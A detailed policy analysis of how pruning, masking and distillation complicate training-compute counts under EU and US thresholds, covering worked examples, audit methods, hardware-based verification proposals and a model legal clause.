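The recipe sometimes preserves less of the original model's performance. Sreenivas and colleagues also removed 16 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.6 to 16.8, while a narrower version of the same size scored 41.2. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning raised the shallower model's score only to 23.9, about half the original model's score.

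### Counting the child with and without its parent

Minitron 8B has 8.27 billion parameters. Its parent, Nemotron-4 15B, has 15.6 billion and trained on 8 trillion tokens:

| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Retraining the child: 6 × (8.27 × 10^9) × (9.4 × 10^10) | 4.7 × 10^21 |
| Running the teacher: 2 × (15.6 × 10^9) × (9.4 × 10^10) | 2.9 × 10^21 |
| Training the parent: 6 × (15.6 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) | 7.5 × 10^23 |

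Retraining alone takes 4.7 × 10^21 operations. Adding the parent's training brings the total to about 7.5 × 10^23, above the Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. Muralidharan and colleagues also trained 15 candidate shapes for the child on 1.8 billion tokens each before choosing one. That adds roughly 1.3 × 10^21 operations, which is small compared with the parent's training but more than a quarter of the retraining.

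Even the compute count for the smaller model alone can be uncertain, as with Meta's 1B and 3B models. According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta pruned them from Llama 3.1 8B in one step, then distilled them from both the 8B model and the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Meta says the 3B model beats the similar models Gemma 2 2.6B and Phi 3.5-mini on tasks such as summarising and following instructions. The announcement does not include a comparison with the same model trained from scratch.

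The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, gives up to 9 trillion training tokens and the chip hours for each model. The hardware estimates below use the Commission's assumption of 50% utilisation:

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.23 billion | 3.21 billion |
| H100 hours | 370,000 | 460,000 |
| Parameter-based estimate | 6.6 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Hardware-based estimate | 6.6 × 10^23 | 8.2 × 10^23 |
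| Parameter-based estimate plus the 8B parent | 7.9 × 10^23 | 8.9 × 10^23 |

For the 1B model, the two estimates differ by a factor of ten and fall on opposite sides of 10^23 FLOP. They would agree only if the chips had run at 5% utilisation. The model card gives no reason for the gap, and producing the teachers' outputs doesn't account for it, because the card lists those 86,000 hours separately.

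One of the anonymized examples in the European Commission's annex, "Model H", has a billion parameters and took 370,000 H100 hours to train, which matches Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 1B. If Model H is Llama 3.2 1B, the Commission counted 6.5 × 10^23 operations for it and did not include the compute used to train the 8B model it was cut from.

That is some evidence that the Commission leaves out a parent model's compute when it applies the 10^23 criterion, for which developers count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. But the Commission used the example to illustrate the hardware formula, and may not have considered how Meta made the model. The example also doesn't show whether the parent's compute counts at 10^25, where the cumulative total applies.

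### Reused weights and a distillation parent

The Commission's annex includes the compute behind reused weights in the cumulative total but exempts the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. Both rules apply to a pruned and distilled model, because the same parent model supplies its weights and acts as its teacher.

Suppose the developer of the reference run trains the dense 500-billion-parameter model, cuts it down to 100 billion parameters, and retrains the smaller model by distillation on a trillion tokens. Retraining takes 6 × 10^23 operations, and running the original model as the teacher takes 10^24. The smaller model's total is 1.6 × 10^24 if the original model's training is exempt, and 3.2 × 10^25 if it counts.

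The first arguments for the exemption come from the Commission's wording. The Commission introduces its exclusions with "By contrast" immediately after the rule on reused weights, so a developer can read them as exceptions to that rule. The exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which suggests that the Commission expected some overlap between teacher and student. The rule on reused weights also refers to "combined" weights, and pruning does not combine weights.

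A developer could also accept that the rule applies but count only the training of the weights that survived. A fifth of the reference model's parameters survive, so this would add 6 × 10^24 operations instead of 3 × 10^25. The new model's total would be 7.6 × 10^24, still under the threshold. This method is hard to defend, though, because the surviving weights were trained together with the deleted ones.

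The argument for counting the parent's training is that the exemption covers the parent's role as a teacher, but in pruning the parent also supplies the smaller model's initial weights. The rule on reused weights lists weight initialisation as an example. Erben and colleagues' first question also supports counting the parent's training, because that training directly updated parameters that are still in the final model.

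The exemption would also be very easy to exploit if it overrode the rule on reused weights. The developer could delete 1% of the reference model's parameters and distil the rest on a billion tokens. The developer would then count only about 4 × 10^21 operations, including the teacher's forward passes, for a model that was 99% the same as one trained with 3 × 10^25.

Counting the parent's training compute is therefore the stronger reading when its weights carry over. The guidelines also support this reading because they treat later work by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. The exemption still clearly covers teachers that supply only outputs. For Llama 3.2, the count would include the training of the 8B parent but not the 70B teacher.

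In *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), Mistral's researchers describe their own method in similar terms, as "a form of continual pretraining of the parent model with weight pruning". They cut a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion, then to 8 billion and 3 billion, distilling after each cut. The new models trained on between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3. On a mathematics test, the new 14B model scored 67.6, Qwen 3 14B scored 62.0 and the parent model scored 55.8. On a revised version of MMLU, they scored 82.0, 83.7 and 82.7 respectively.

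The paper doesn't give the parent's token count, so an outsider can't calculate the full totals. But each model in the chain starts from the one before it, so if each total includes the compute behind the reused weights, the 3B model has the highest total of the three, although it scored lowest on every test in the paper's comparison with the parent. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a similar chain, with an intermediate model about half the parent's size before the final one.

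### When a different company does the pruning

The rule on reused weights would be hard to apply to a company that downloads someone else's model, since the company may not know how much compute the original took. The Commission has a separate test for these companies. A company that modifies another provider's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

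For a company that prunes a model with N parameters to n parameters, and counts only the retraining, the test becomes

retraining tokens > (N ÷ 3n) × original tokens.

The more parameters a company removes, the more tokens it has to retrain on before it becomes a provider. If it keeps half the parameters, it has to retrain on more than two thirds as many tokens as the parent was trained on. If it keeps a fifth, it needs more than one and two thirds times as many.

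Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 8B falls far below the compute threshold for a modification. Training the original took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations, and the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10^23. Nvidia retrained 4.5 billion parameters on 94 billion tokens, which took 2.5 × 10^21 operations, about a hundredth of the threshold. It would have needed nearly 9 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

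If the company can't know or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise.

Mistral NeMo is a useful example because its token count is undisclosed. Suppose that another company follows the recipe of Sreenivas and colleagues. It lacks the parent's training data, so it first trains the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of its own data, then distils the pruned model on 380 billion:

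| Compute included | Running total |
|---|---|
| Retraining the 8.4-billion-parameter child | 1.9 × 10^22 |
| Adapting the 12.2-billion-parameter teacher | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Running the teacher during distillation | 3.6 × 10^22 |

The company exceeds the fallback value of 3.3 × 10^22 only if it counts all three. Whether it must count the adaptation may depend on which model it prunes. If it prunes the adapted teacher, the child inherits weights from the adaptation. If it prunes the original and adapts the teacher separately, the adaptation is only part of the distillation parent's training. Sreenivas and colleagues found that the two approaches worked about equally well.

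A rough estimate of the original compute would remove the problem. Sreenivas and colleagues list 8 trillion training tokens for Mistral 7B, an earlier model from the same company. If NeMo used as many, its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is 2 × 10^23, far above anything in the table. The fallback is stricter than the real rule for any original model above the relevant threshold. Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate the original compute, and original providers can save them the trouble by publishing it.

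A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document the modification and cover the new training data in its copyright policy and public data summary. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the original provider may also have to comply. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full set of obligations.

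The one-third rule treats other companies very differently from the original developer. If another company cut the reference model down to 100 billion parameters and distilled it on a trillion tokens, the modification would take 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That is about 5% of the original compute, so the company would not become a provider. If the original developer made an identical model, it would have to count 3.2 × 10^25 operations on the stronger reading of the annex.

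### How much of a teacher's compute to count

Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, argues that leaving out the teacher model's compute undermines compute thresholds. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, produce its outputs and train the student, but most policies count only the last. The article's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. As leading companies distil more of their models, a threshold based on the student's training run will increasingly underestimate their capabilities.

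Counting every parent and teacher in full would have the opposite problem of capturing weak models. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, is small enough to run on a phone. If Meta trained the model's 70B teacher on 15 trillion tokens, as it did the 8B parent, the 1B model's total would be about 7.1 × 10^24 operations, more than a hundred times the count based on its own parameters. Using Llama 3.1 405B as another teacher would have put the total far above the European threshold.

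A teacher's compute is also a poor predictor of what its student learns. In the *Ministral 3* experiments, Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher during pre-training than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. Counting a teacher's training compute toward its student's total could therefore give the weaker student the higher count.

This objection is weaker when the child keeps most of its parent's weights and nearly all of its ability, as the pruned version of Mistral NeMo did. Counting only the retraining would then badly understate the compute behind the model. Counting the parent's training overstates the compute behind a tiny derivative, but the developer can still contest the classification.

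## Auditing a declared sparse run

An auditor can often tell that a smaller model inherited its parent's weights by comparing the two models. Determining how many operations went into training a pruned model is much harder, because the weights end up almost the same whether the hardware multiplied by the zeros or skipped them.

Suppose a developer prunes the reference run to 20% density after a tenth of the tokens and declares 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the active-parameter count. If the developer only masked the pruned parameters and used ordinary dense routines, the chips executed 3 × 10^25 operations. The finished model would be practically the same either way, so the auditor has to find out how the training ran.

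The declared figure is below the European threshold, so the developer doesn't have to notify the Commission. But the AI Act still requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which the authorities can request. Erben and colleagues note that this documentation must cover training compute, training time, energy consumption and the design of the training process, so an auditor would find the 8.4 × 10^24 figure there.

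### The records an auditor needs

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of their clusters, utilisation, training time, estimation method and architecture, including which parameters are active. For a pruned run, an auditor needs more:

| Record | What an auditor can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip hours | How long the chips were busy: 20.8 million hours for ten thousand H100s over 87 days | What they were computing |
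| Utilisation, and the operation count behind it | Whether the developer counted all parameters (40%) or only active ones (about 11%) | Whether the chips multiplied by the zeros |
| Peak speed assumed | Whether the developer mixed up the sparse and dense speeds | Whether the utilisation figure is right |
| Pruning schedule | The planned active-parameter count for each stage | Whether the developer kept to the plan |
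| Dated masks and checkpoints | When the developer pruned, and how many parameters survived | Whether the chips skipped the rest |
| Training software | Whether it can skip zeros, and in which multiplications | Whether the developer used this version throughout |
| Logs of earlier runs | Whether the mask or starting weights came from another run | Any run missing from the logs |

The pruning date matters because the active-parameter count passes 10^25 if the developer prunes after more than 16.7% of the tokens. Checkpoints (saved copies of the model) can rule this out even if they are far apart. If the developer saved 18 at equal intervals, the first would be dense, at 5.6% of the tokens, and the second would already be pruned, at 11.1%. The count would then be between 7.3 × 10^24 and 8.7 × 10^24, if the dates are genuine. Attention is a bigger concern because including it could raise the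 total to 1.02 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages instead of logs for every chip, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure roughly every 30 minutes and the individual logs would be unwieldy. That is reasonable for a dense run, but in a pruned run an average over the whole period would conceal any change in speed when the developer pruned, so the auditor needs separate figures for each stage.

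### Why the usual comparison misses this run

The first method Erben and colleagues propose is to compare the hardware-based estimate with the parameter-based one. At 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives 3 × 10^25 for this run. The parameter formula, applied to the active parameters in each stage, gives 8.4 × 10^24, which is lower by a factor of about 3.6.

Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across the models they examined, and they cite an earlier comparison in which the difference was at most a factor of two. A factor of 3.6 is therefore too large to attribute to ordinary error. But they call a gap implausible, and evidence of non-compliance, only when it exceeds a factor of ten, so an auditor who applied that test would pass this run.

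No run with this schedule could fail the test. Training on the first tenth of the tokens, when every parameter is active, uses a tenth of the dense total. Even if the developer then removed almost every parameter, the gap would stay below a factor of ten.

A limit of two would catch this run but miss milder cases. If a developer masks 40% of the parameters throughout, the gap is only 1.7. A lower limit would also flag more models whose gaps have nothing to do with sparsity. The two estimates for Llama 3.2 1B differ by a factor of ten, though Meta mentions no mask in the model card. Recomputing intermediate results can also cause a gap without any sparsity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares 10^25 operations for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Recomputation on that scale wouldn't explain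 a gap of 3.6 by itself, but it could explain a gap close to the average.

The developer's records can also fail to show the gap. If the developer calculates utilisation from active parameters, it gets about 11%, and the hardware formula then also gives 8.4 × 10^24. The two estimates agree because both leave out operations on zeroed weights.

Software that really skips zeros can have low utilisation, although a figure of 11%, below the usual range of 20% to 60%, might make an auditor suspicious. The routine that Badour and colleagues wrote did a twentieth of the dense arithmetic in a bit more than a quarter of the time, so its rate of operations was about a sixth of the dense rate. If sparse routines reduced the reference run's rate by as much, the pruned stage would take slightly longer than with ordinary masking, despite needing a fifth of the operations.

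Chip hours and utilisation can look much the same for a developer whose chips multiplied every zero and one whose chips skipped the zeros slowly. Only the first developer left operations out of its declaration. The auditor needs evidence about the software to tell the two apart.

### Checking whether the chips skipped the zeros

The early-pruned run offers a convenient first test, because the developer trained the same model with and without pruning on the same chips. Before pruning, ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation process about 115 billion tokens a day. The table shows what should happen afterwards if utilisation stays the same:

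| | First trillion tokens | Other nine trillion | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips multiply by zeros | 9 days | 78 days | 87 days |
| Chips skip zeros | 9 days | 16 days | 24 days |

If training speed rises fivefold and the developer added no chips, the software is almost certainly doing less computation per token. If the speed doesn't change, the most likely explanation is ordinary masking, but a slow sparse routine would look similar.

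The second test settles most of the remaining doubt. The auditor, or an expert the auditor trusts, reruns a few training steps on the same type of chip with a profiler, a tool that lists the routines a program runs and how long each takes. If the profiler lists ordinary dense multiplications on grids as large as the unpruned network's, the chips multiplied by the zeros instead of skipping them.

The auditor has to check the backward pass as well as the forward pass, because software can skip zeros in one multiplication but not another, as in some training with 2:4 sparsity. The auditor can then add up the operations in each step and multiply by the number of steps in each stage to get an executed count that doesn't depend on the developer's utilisation figure.

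A rerun shows what the software does now. To connect it to the original run, the auditor needs dated versions of the code and some evidence that the chips ran that code, such as step times in the original logs that match the rerun's.

If the developer removed whole channels, as in the early-bird experiments, the check is simpler, because the checkpoints after pruning contain smaller grids with no masked entries.

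### Evidence from other sources

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the provider supplies every input. They therefore consider several other sources of evidence.

A cloud company's billing and performance records could confirm that the developer used 20.8 million chip hours. At the chips' full peak speed, that would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations, an upper limit for the run. The count is a useful check on the developer's chip hours because the cloud company doesn't need to know anything about the mask, but it doesn't show whether the chips skipped zeros.

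The records may also be hard to obtain. Some developers own their data centres or are closely tied to the company that owns them, and others can split their work between several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud provider for the data and submit it as proof.

**Energy use.** An auditor could estimate chip hours from the electricity that the training consumed. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws one kilowatt, the 87-day run would use about 21 million kilowatt-hours and a 24-day run about 6 million. A developer that claimed to have finished in 24 days would struggle to explain the higher figure. Energy is a poor guide to the number of operations, though, because pruning can cut energy use by less than it cuts the arithmetic, as it did for You and colleagues.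 Metered data from the electricity supplier would be better evidence than the developer's own estimate, which is all the Act requires.

A regulator could use scaling laws to estimate training compute from a model's performance, then check whether the declared figure is too low. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models supposedly well below the threshold.

The method would probably clear the pruned run even if its chips had executed 3 × 10^25 operations. If Jin and colleagues' proposed law holds, the model performs like a dense one trained with the declared amount of compute. The method could also make an honest developer look suspicious if the developer had an unusually efficient sparse training method or better data.

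**Whistleblowers.** The developer's engineers know whether their software skips zeros, and they can explain why a count changed between an internal report and a declaration. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But the Commission has no explicit rule on masked parameters, so an engineer who knows that the chips executed 3 × 10^25 operations may not know whether declaring 8.4 × 10^24 was a breach they could report.

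### Training records that are hard to fake

A more ambitious approach would let an auditor test the developer's records instead of trusting them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for large training runs that would work as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses the training, saves the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a short fingerprint of it that the developer can't change later.
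2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, with the data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and collect the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer produces the matching transcript, and the inspectors rerun short segments to check that it is genuine.

A register of who owns each chip would stop developers from keeping chips out of the sample to be inspected. Shavit calculated that, for a company with 100,000 H100s, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that used at least 2 × 10^25 operations.

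The system could help with sparse runs in particular. Inspectors need to know which part of a chip's memory contains the weights, and Shavit considers saving a copy of the program running on the chip as one way to find out. That copy would also show which multiplication routines the chip was using. The proposal would also require every run to start from random values that inspectors can reproduce, so that a developer couldn't pass off one long run as several short ones. This rule would expose a pruned model that began with trained weights, but not a search that passed on only its mask, because the final run would still start from random values.

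Shavit left open how to prove that a transcript is genuine. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud gave a partial answer in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They found that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on than new text. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the data the developer says it trained on last, the developer may have skipped that data or invented the checkpoint. The auditor can then rerun the suspicious segment of training and compare the resulting weights with the declared ones.

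Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining. For the masked run, 1.3% of the executed count is 4 × 10^23 operations. A large company could supply that much compute, but most outside auditors could not.

Choi and colleagues tested their methods on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. They don't claim the methods are provably secure. A developer that added a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments could escape detection. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which counts toward the European total.

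If an auditor retrains a segment of a sparse run with the declared data and mask, the weights will come out nearly the same whether the software skips the zeros or multiplies by them. An auditor can therefore use a genuine transcript to establish how many tokens the model trained on and when the developer pruned it, which is enough to confirm the active-parameter count but not the executed count.

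### Progress since 2023

Later work has made retraining checks more exact. Chips round their results as they add, so the order of the additions can change the answer. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) give an example of a short calculation that comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. They worked out the order and rounding that three generations of Nvidia chips use, and reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

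Exact replay might show whether software skipped zeros, because a sparse routine can group the surviving numbers differently from a dense one, which would slightly change the rounding. This is only a possibility, since Badash and colleagues developed their method for ordinary dense multiplications.

Cryptographic proofs are further from practical use. In principle, a developer could prove that it carried out a training run correctly without revealing the model or data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as requiring too much computation to be practical for large language models. It cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a small image classifier. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take more than three months.

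Liang and colleagues instead give a method for proving how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights before the auditor chooses the test data, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this method to make the performance comparison more reliable, but would learn nothing from it about how much compute the training took.

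Other researchers want developers to account for everything their chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold, by verifying all the work in its data centres and showing that the total matched their capacity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting raw evidence for such accounts from the data that enters and leaves a cluster, though checking whether the declared work follows the rules is a separate task.

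Compute accounting would reveal the operations missing from the masked run's declaration. Over 87 days, the developer's chips would have executed 3 × 10^25 operations, but the declaration would account for only 8.4 × 10^24. The remaining 2.2 × 10^25 would be enough for an undeclared run at more than twice the European threshold. To show that there was no such run, the developer would have to disclose that the chips had performed those operations on zeros.

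The accounts therefore need to include executed operations even if the law counts only active parameters. Leaving them out would also weaken other checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using compute accounting to limit how much computation a developer could use to forge training records. If 2.2 × 10^25 operations were unexplained, the developer would have ample computation for a forgery.

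### Who can demand the records

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Article 91 of the AI Act allows it to request documents and information from a provider, which should cover chip hours, pruning schedules, masks and logs. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model and request access, including to source code. The Commission would need to ask specifically for the training software and, ideally, a supervised rerun on the developer's chips, because access to the finished model wouldn't be enough here.

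Few people are available to use these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for the unit that will use the new powers. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

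A policy researcher at the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible with so few staff, but it makes a model declared at 8.4 × 10^24 unlikely to be a priority.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to pay for annual audits from 2028. But a company that undercounts its training compute and so falls below the threshold doesn't have to hire an auditor who might find the error. California's registry of AI auditors doesn't solve this problem, because registration doesn't in itself entitle an auditor to see a developer's training logs.

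The Commission could not have used its new powers to audit a compute declaration before August 2026, and an investigation it opened then might still be confidential. The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away.

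## Rules against under-counting, compared on the same cases

An auditor can only check a declared count against a rule, and the current laws are ambiguous about both masked zeros and mask searches. The table compares the counts for four earlier cases. Three start from the reference run's 500-billion-parameter network, and the fourth is DeepSeek-V3. "EU" marks totals above 10^25 and "US" marks those above 10^26.

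| Case | Executed | Active-parameter | Dense-equivalent | Whole pipeline, executed | Whole pipeline, active-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative search, eleven runs, masked | 3 × 10^25 (EU) | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 (EU) | 3.3 × 10^26 (EU, US) | 1.4 × 10^26 (EU, US) |
| Pruned to 20% after a tenth of the tokens, masked | 3 × 10^25 (EU) | 8.4 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 (EU) | 3 × 10^25 (EU) | 8.4 × 10^24 |
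| Mixture of experts (DeepSeek-V3) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 (EU) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Pruned derivative with 100 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 (EU) | 3.2 × 10^25 (EU) |

The first three columns of figures cover only the final run. V3's executed count is slightly higher than its active-parameter count, mainly because it includes attention. The derivative's totals include the compute used to run its teacher, and its dense-equivalent count assumes that the developer retrained all 500 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens.

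If developers count only active parameters in the final run, all four models are exempt. A dense-equivalent count covers V3, although its training never executed that many operations, and exempts the derivative, although its weights came from a run of 3 × 10^25 operations. Only a count of the operations executed across the whole pipeline covers the three pruned models and exempts V3. Whether the early-pruned run should be covered is doubtful, because if Jin and colleagues' law holds, it performs like a dense model trained with 8.4 × 10^24 operations.

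### Counting what the chips did

The first candidate rule is to count every operation executed, including multiplications by zero. It comes almost directly from *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, in which Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) say developers should count all the compute they use to develop the final system. One of their examples is multiplication by zero, which the hardware performs even when the model doesn't need it in theory.

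They also mention dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. Dropout is a good reason to be wary of any general discount for zeros, because developers of dense models could claim the discount too. If a developer dropped 10% of the inputs to every matrix, the discount would lower the count for a dense run from 1.1 × 10^25 operations to 9.9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold.

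Counting executed operations gives a total of 3 × 10^25 each for the masked search's final run and the early-pruned run. It doesn't fix the under-count of the derivative, whose chips performed few operations after the parent was finished. It also covers some weak models, such as one with a fixed random mask that performs no better than a small dense network. Two nearly identical models can also get different totals if one developer's software skips zeros and the other's doesn't.

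The rule adds little work for developers, since they already track chip hours, and an auditor can check compliance by rerunning a few training steps. But "every operation" needs limits. Casper and colleagues would count even results that developers recompute to save memory, because they think excluding them invites gaming. The Commission's exemption for this recomputation seems reasonable, since repeating the arithmetic doesn't change the model, but developers should still have to list it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise a similar question about runs that fail and restart from a checkpoint. Under this rule, the lost steps would count.

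Under the second rule, the developer would start from the dense-equivalent count and subtract operations on zeros only where records show that the software skipped them. No published proposal contains the rule in this form, but it builds on the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend, in which developers justify every exemption and estimate.

With good records, the result is the same as under the first rule. Without them, V3's total would rise from 3.7 × 10^24 to the dense-equivalent figure of 6 × 10^25. DeepSeek could use its chip hours to show that its chips, even at their 8-bit peak, could have performed no more than 1.9 × 10^25 operations during pre-training. That rules out the dense-equivalent figure but doesn't prove that the model was below the European threshold, so DeepSeek would also need to document its router and its utilisation.

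The rule would also stop developers of models with 2:4 weights from claiming savings on the weight gradients, which still take the full arithmetic.

Honest developers with poor logs are most at risk of being wrongly covered. Casper and colleagues concede that detailed accounting can be burdensome and that sharing sensitive information with regulators creates a security risk. The benefit is that developers, who alone have the evidence, have a reason to keep it.

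### Including the runs behind the weights and the mask

A third rule would count any run that produced the final weights or mask. This extends the Commission's annex, which includes runs that produced the weights, to those that produced the mask. The accounting principles go further and would count everything the developer did upstream, including discarded branches and teacher models.

This rule matters most for the iterative search and the derivative. It has no effect on the early-pruned run, which contains its own search, so it has to be combined with a rule on zeros.

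Casper and colleagues give V3 as an example of why teachers' training should count. DeepSeek partly trained V3 on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model, but the widely quoted $6 million cost leaves out R1's training. Other teachers could add far more to a model's operation count, but R1 would add only modestly to V3's because it started from V3's base model. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a closely related model, took about a fifth as much compute as that base model's pre-training. If R1's took about the same, V3's total would rise from 3.7 × 10^24 to roughly 4.4 × 10^24 operations.

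The rule needs a limit on which earlier compute it counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a model above the threshold to discover a better architecture, then training a new model with that architecture below the threshold. They ask whether the first model's compute should count toward the second, and what should happen if people did much of the work. A mask is a simple case of an architecture found by an earlier run, but it's also a specific file that the final run loads. A rule limited to weights and masks therefore avoids having to trace where an idea came from.

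Free resources from other companies need an exemption, because their users often can't find out how much compute went into them. Casper and colleagues propose one, but suggest that regulators might still count resources that the developer itself released within about six months before starting the new model. That window is too short for masks, because a developer could publish its mask, wait seven months and then omit the compute used to find it. Counting the developer's own earlier runs, however old they are, would be safer.

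*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* offers a simpler approach for reused models, which is to allow for a compute saving of up to about ten times. One way to do this is to multiply the declared compute by ten, which would bring the derivative to 1.6 × 10^25 and the final run of the iterative search to 3.2 × 10^25, close to the compute used to train the dense network it matches. But a multiplier fails when the new training is very small. If a developer deleted 1% of the reference model and distilled the rest on a billion tokens, ten times the new compute would still be only about 4 × 10^22.

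Counting the full earlier run captures that model, but also captures small derivatives much weaker than their parents. Developers would have to record where each model's weights and mask came from. An auditor can detect inherited weights by comparing the models, but a mask search may leave no trace outside the developer's logs.

### Filing early, filing two figures and fixing the peak speed

The fourth rule, reporting the executed and dense-equivalent counts together, is also new as a legal requirement, though Wu and colleagues report research results under two counts. The developer of the masked early-pruned run would report 3 × 10^25 for both counts. If it had removed whole channels instead, it would report 8.4 × 10^24 executed and 3 × 10^25 dense-equivalent. A gap between the figures means that the developer claims to have skipped operations, so the regulator knows to check that claim.

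The second figure takes almost no effort to calculate, and the regulator needs only the network's original size and the number of tokens to verify it. But developers who file nothing would report neither figure. Requiring a short filing when either figure exceeds the threshold would solve this, but would also cover mixture-of-experts models such as V3. The derivative would still not require a filing, because both of its figures are low.

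*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a good case for tolerating such over-coverage where the only duty is to register. Some companies would do more paperwork than the regulator intended, but the government would learn much more about what developers are building. The argument is weaker for the European threshold, which also triggers model evaluations and cybersecurity duties. The short filing should not trigger these extra duties by itself.

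Under a fifth rule, the developer would notify the regulator based on its dense plan and correct the figure later. This extends the Commission's existing requirement to estimate compute before training, so the estimate adds little work. The developer of the early-pruned run would notify at 3 × 10^25 instead of waiting to see when the masks settled. This matters if they settle late and the run ends at 1.08 × 10^25.

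Some developers would notify and then turn out to be exempt, including those that remove channels exactly as planned. The regulator would have to process their corrections and would need evidence for each one, or developers could reintroduce the under-count at that stage. For mixture-of-experts models, a dense plan should leave out the experts that the router doesn't select. Otherwise V3 would be counted at 6 × 10^25 and its developer would have to notify.

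The last candidate rule sets a single definition of peak speed. American export controls already use the dense value for chips, and the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule used it for clusters. Extending it to training compute would be new. Heim and Koessler's A100 example uses the dense peak speed without labelling it as dense, which is easy to misread because the chip's advertised sparse speed is twice as high.

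Fixing the definition would have prevented the mistake that caused a dense run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations to be counted as 9.2 × 10^24. It doesn't wrongly cover anyone, costs nothing and is easy to check against the chip's specifications. But it can't correct a utilisation figure that leaves out masked parameters, so the rule should also define utilisation.

### A model clause

The six rules fit into a short clause. The wording is illustrative and doesn't come from any existing law or proposal:

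1. A developer shall count every operation that its hardware executes to train a model, including operations on parameters held at zero. It may leave out operations that only repeat an earlier calculation to save memory.
2. A developer may treat an operation as skipped only if its records show that its software did not execute it.
3. The count shall include every earlier run that produced weights or a mask used in the model, unless an unrelated party carried out that run and made the result freely available.
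4. Before training, the developer shall estimate the count as if it will neither prune nor mask any parameters. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, it shall notify the authority. It may correct the figure later with the records that paragraph 2 requires.
5. Every notification shall state both the executed count and the dense-equivalent count.
6. In a hardware-based estimate, peak speed means the chip's peak for dense matrices in the number format used. Utilisation means the operations executed, divided by those the chips could have performed at that speed.

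The clause gives the four cases the totals in the table's "Whole pipeline, executed" column. The developer of the early-pruned run could correct its figure to 8.4 × 10^24 if it could prove that it had removed whole channels.

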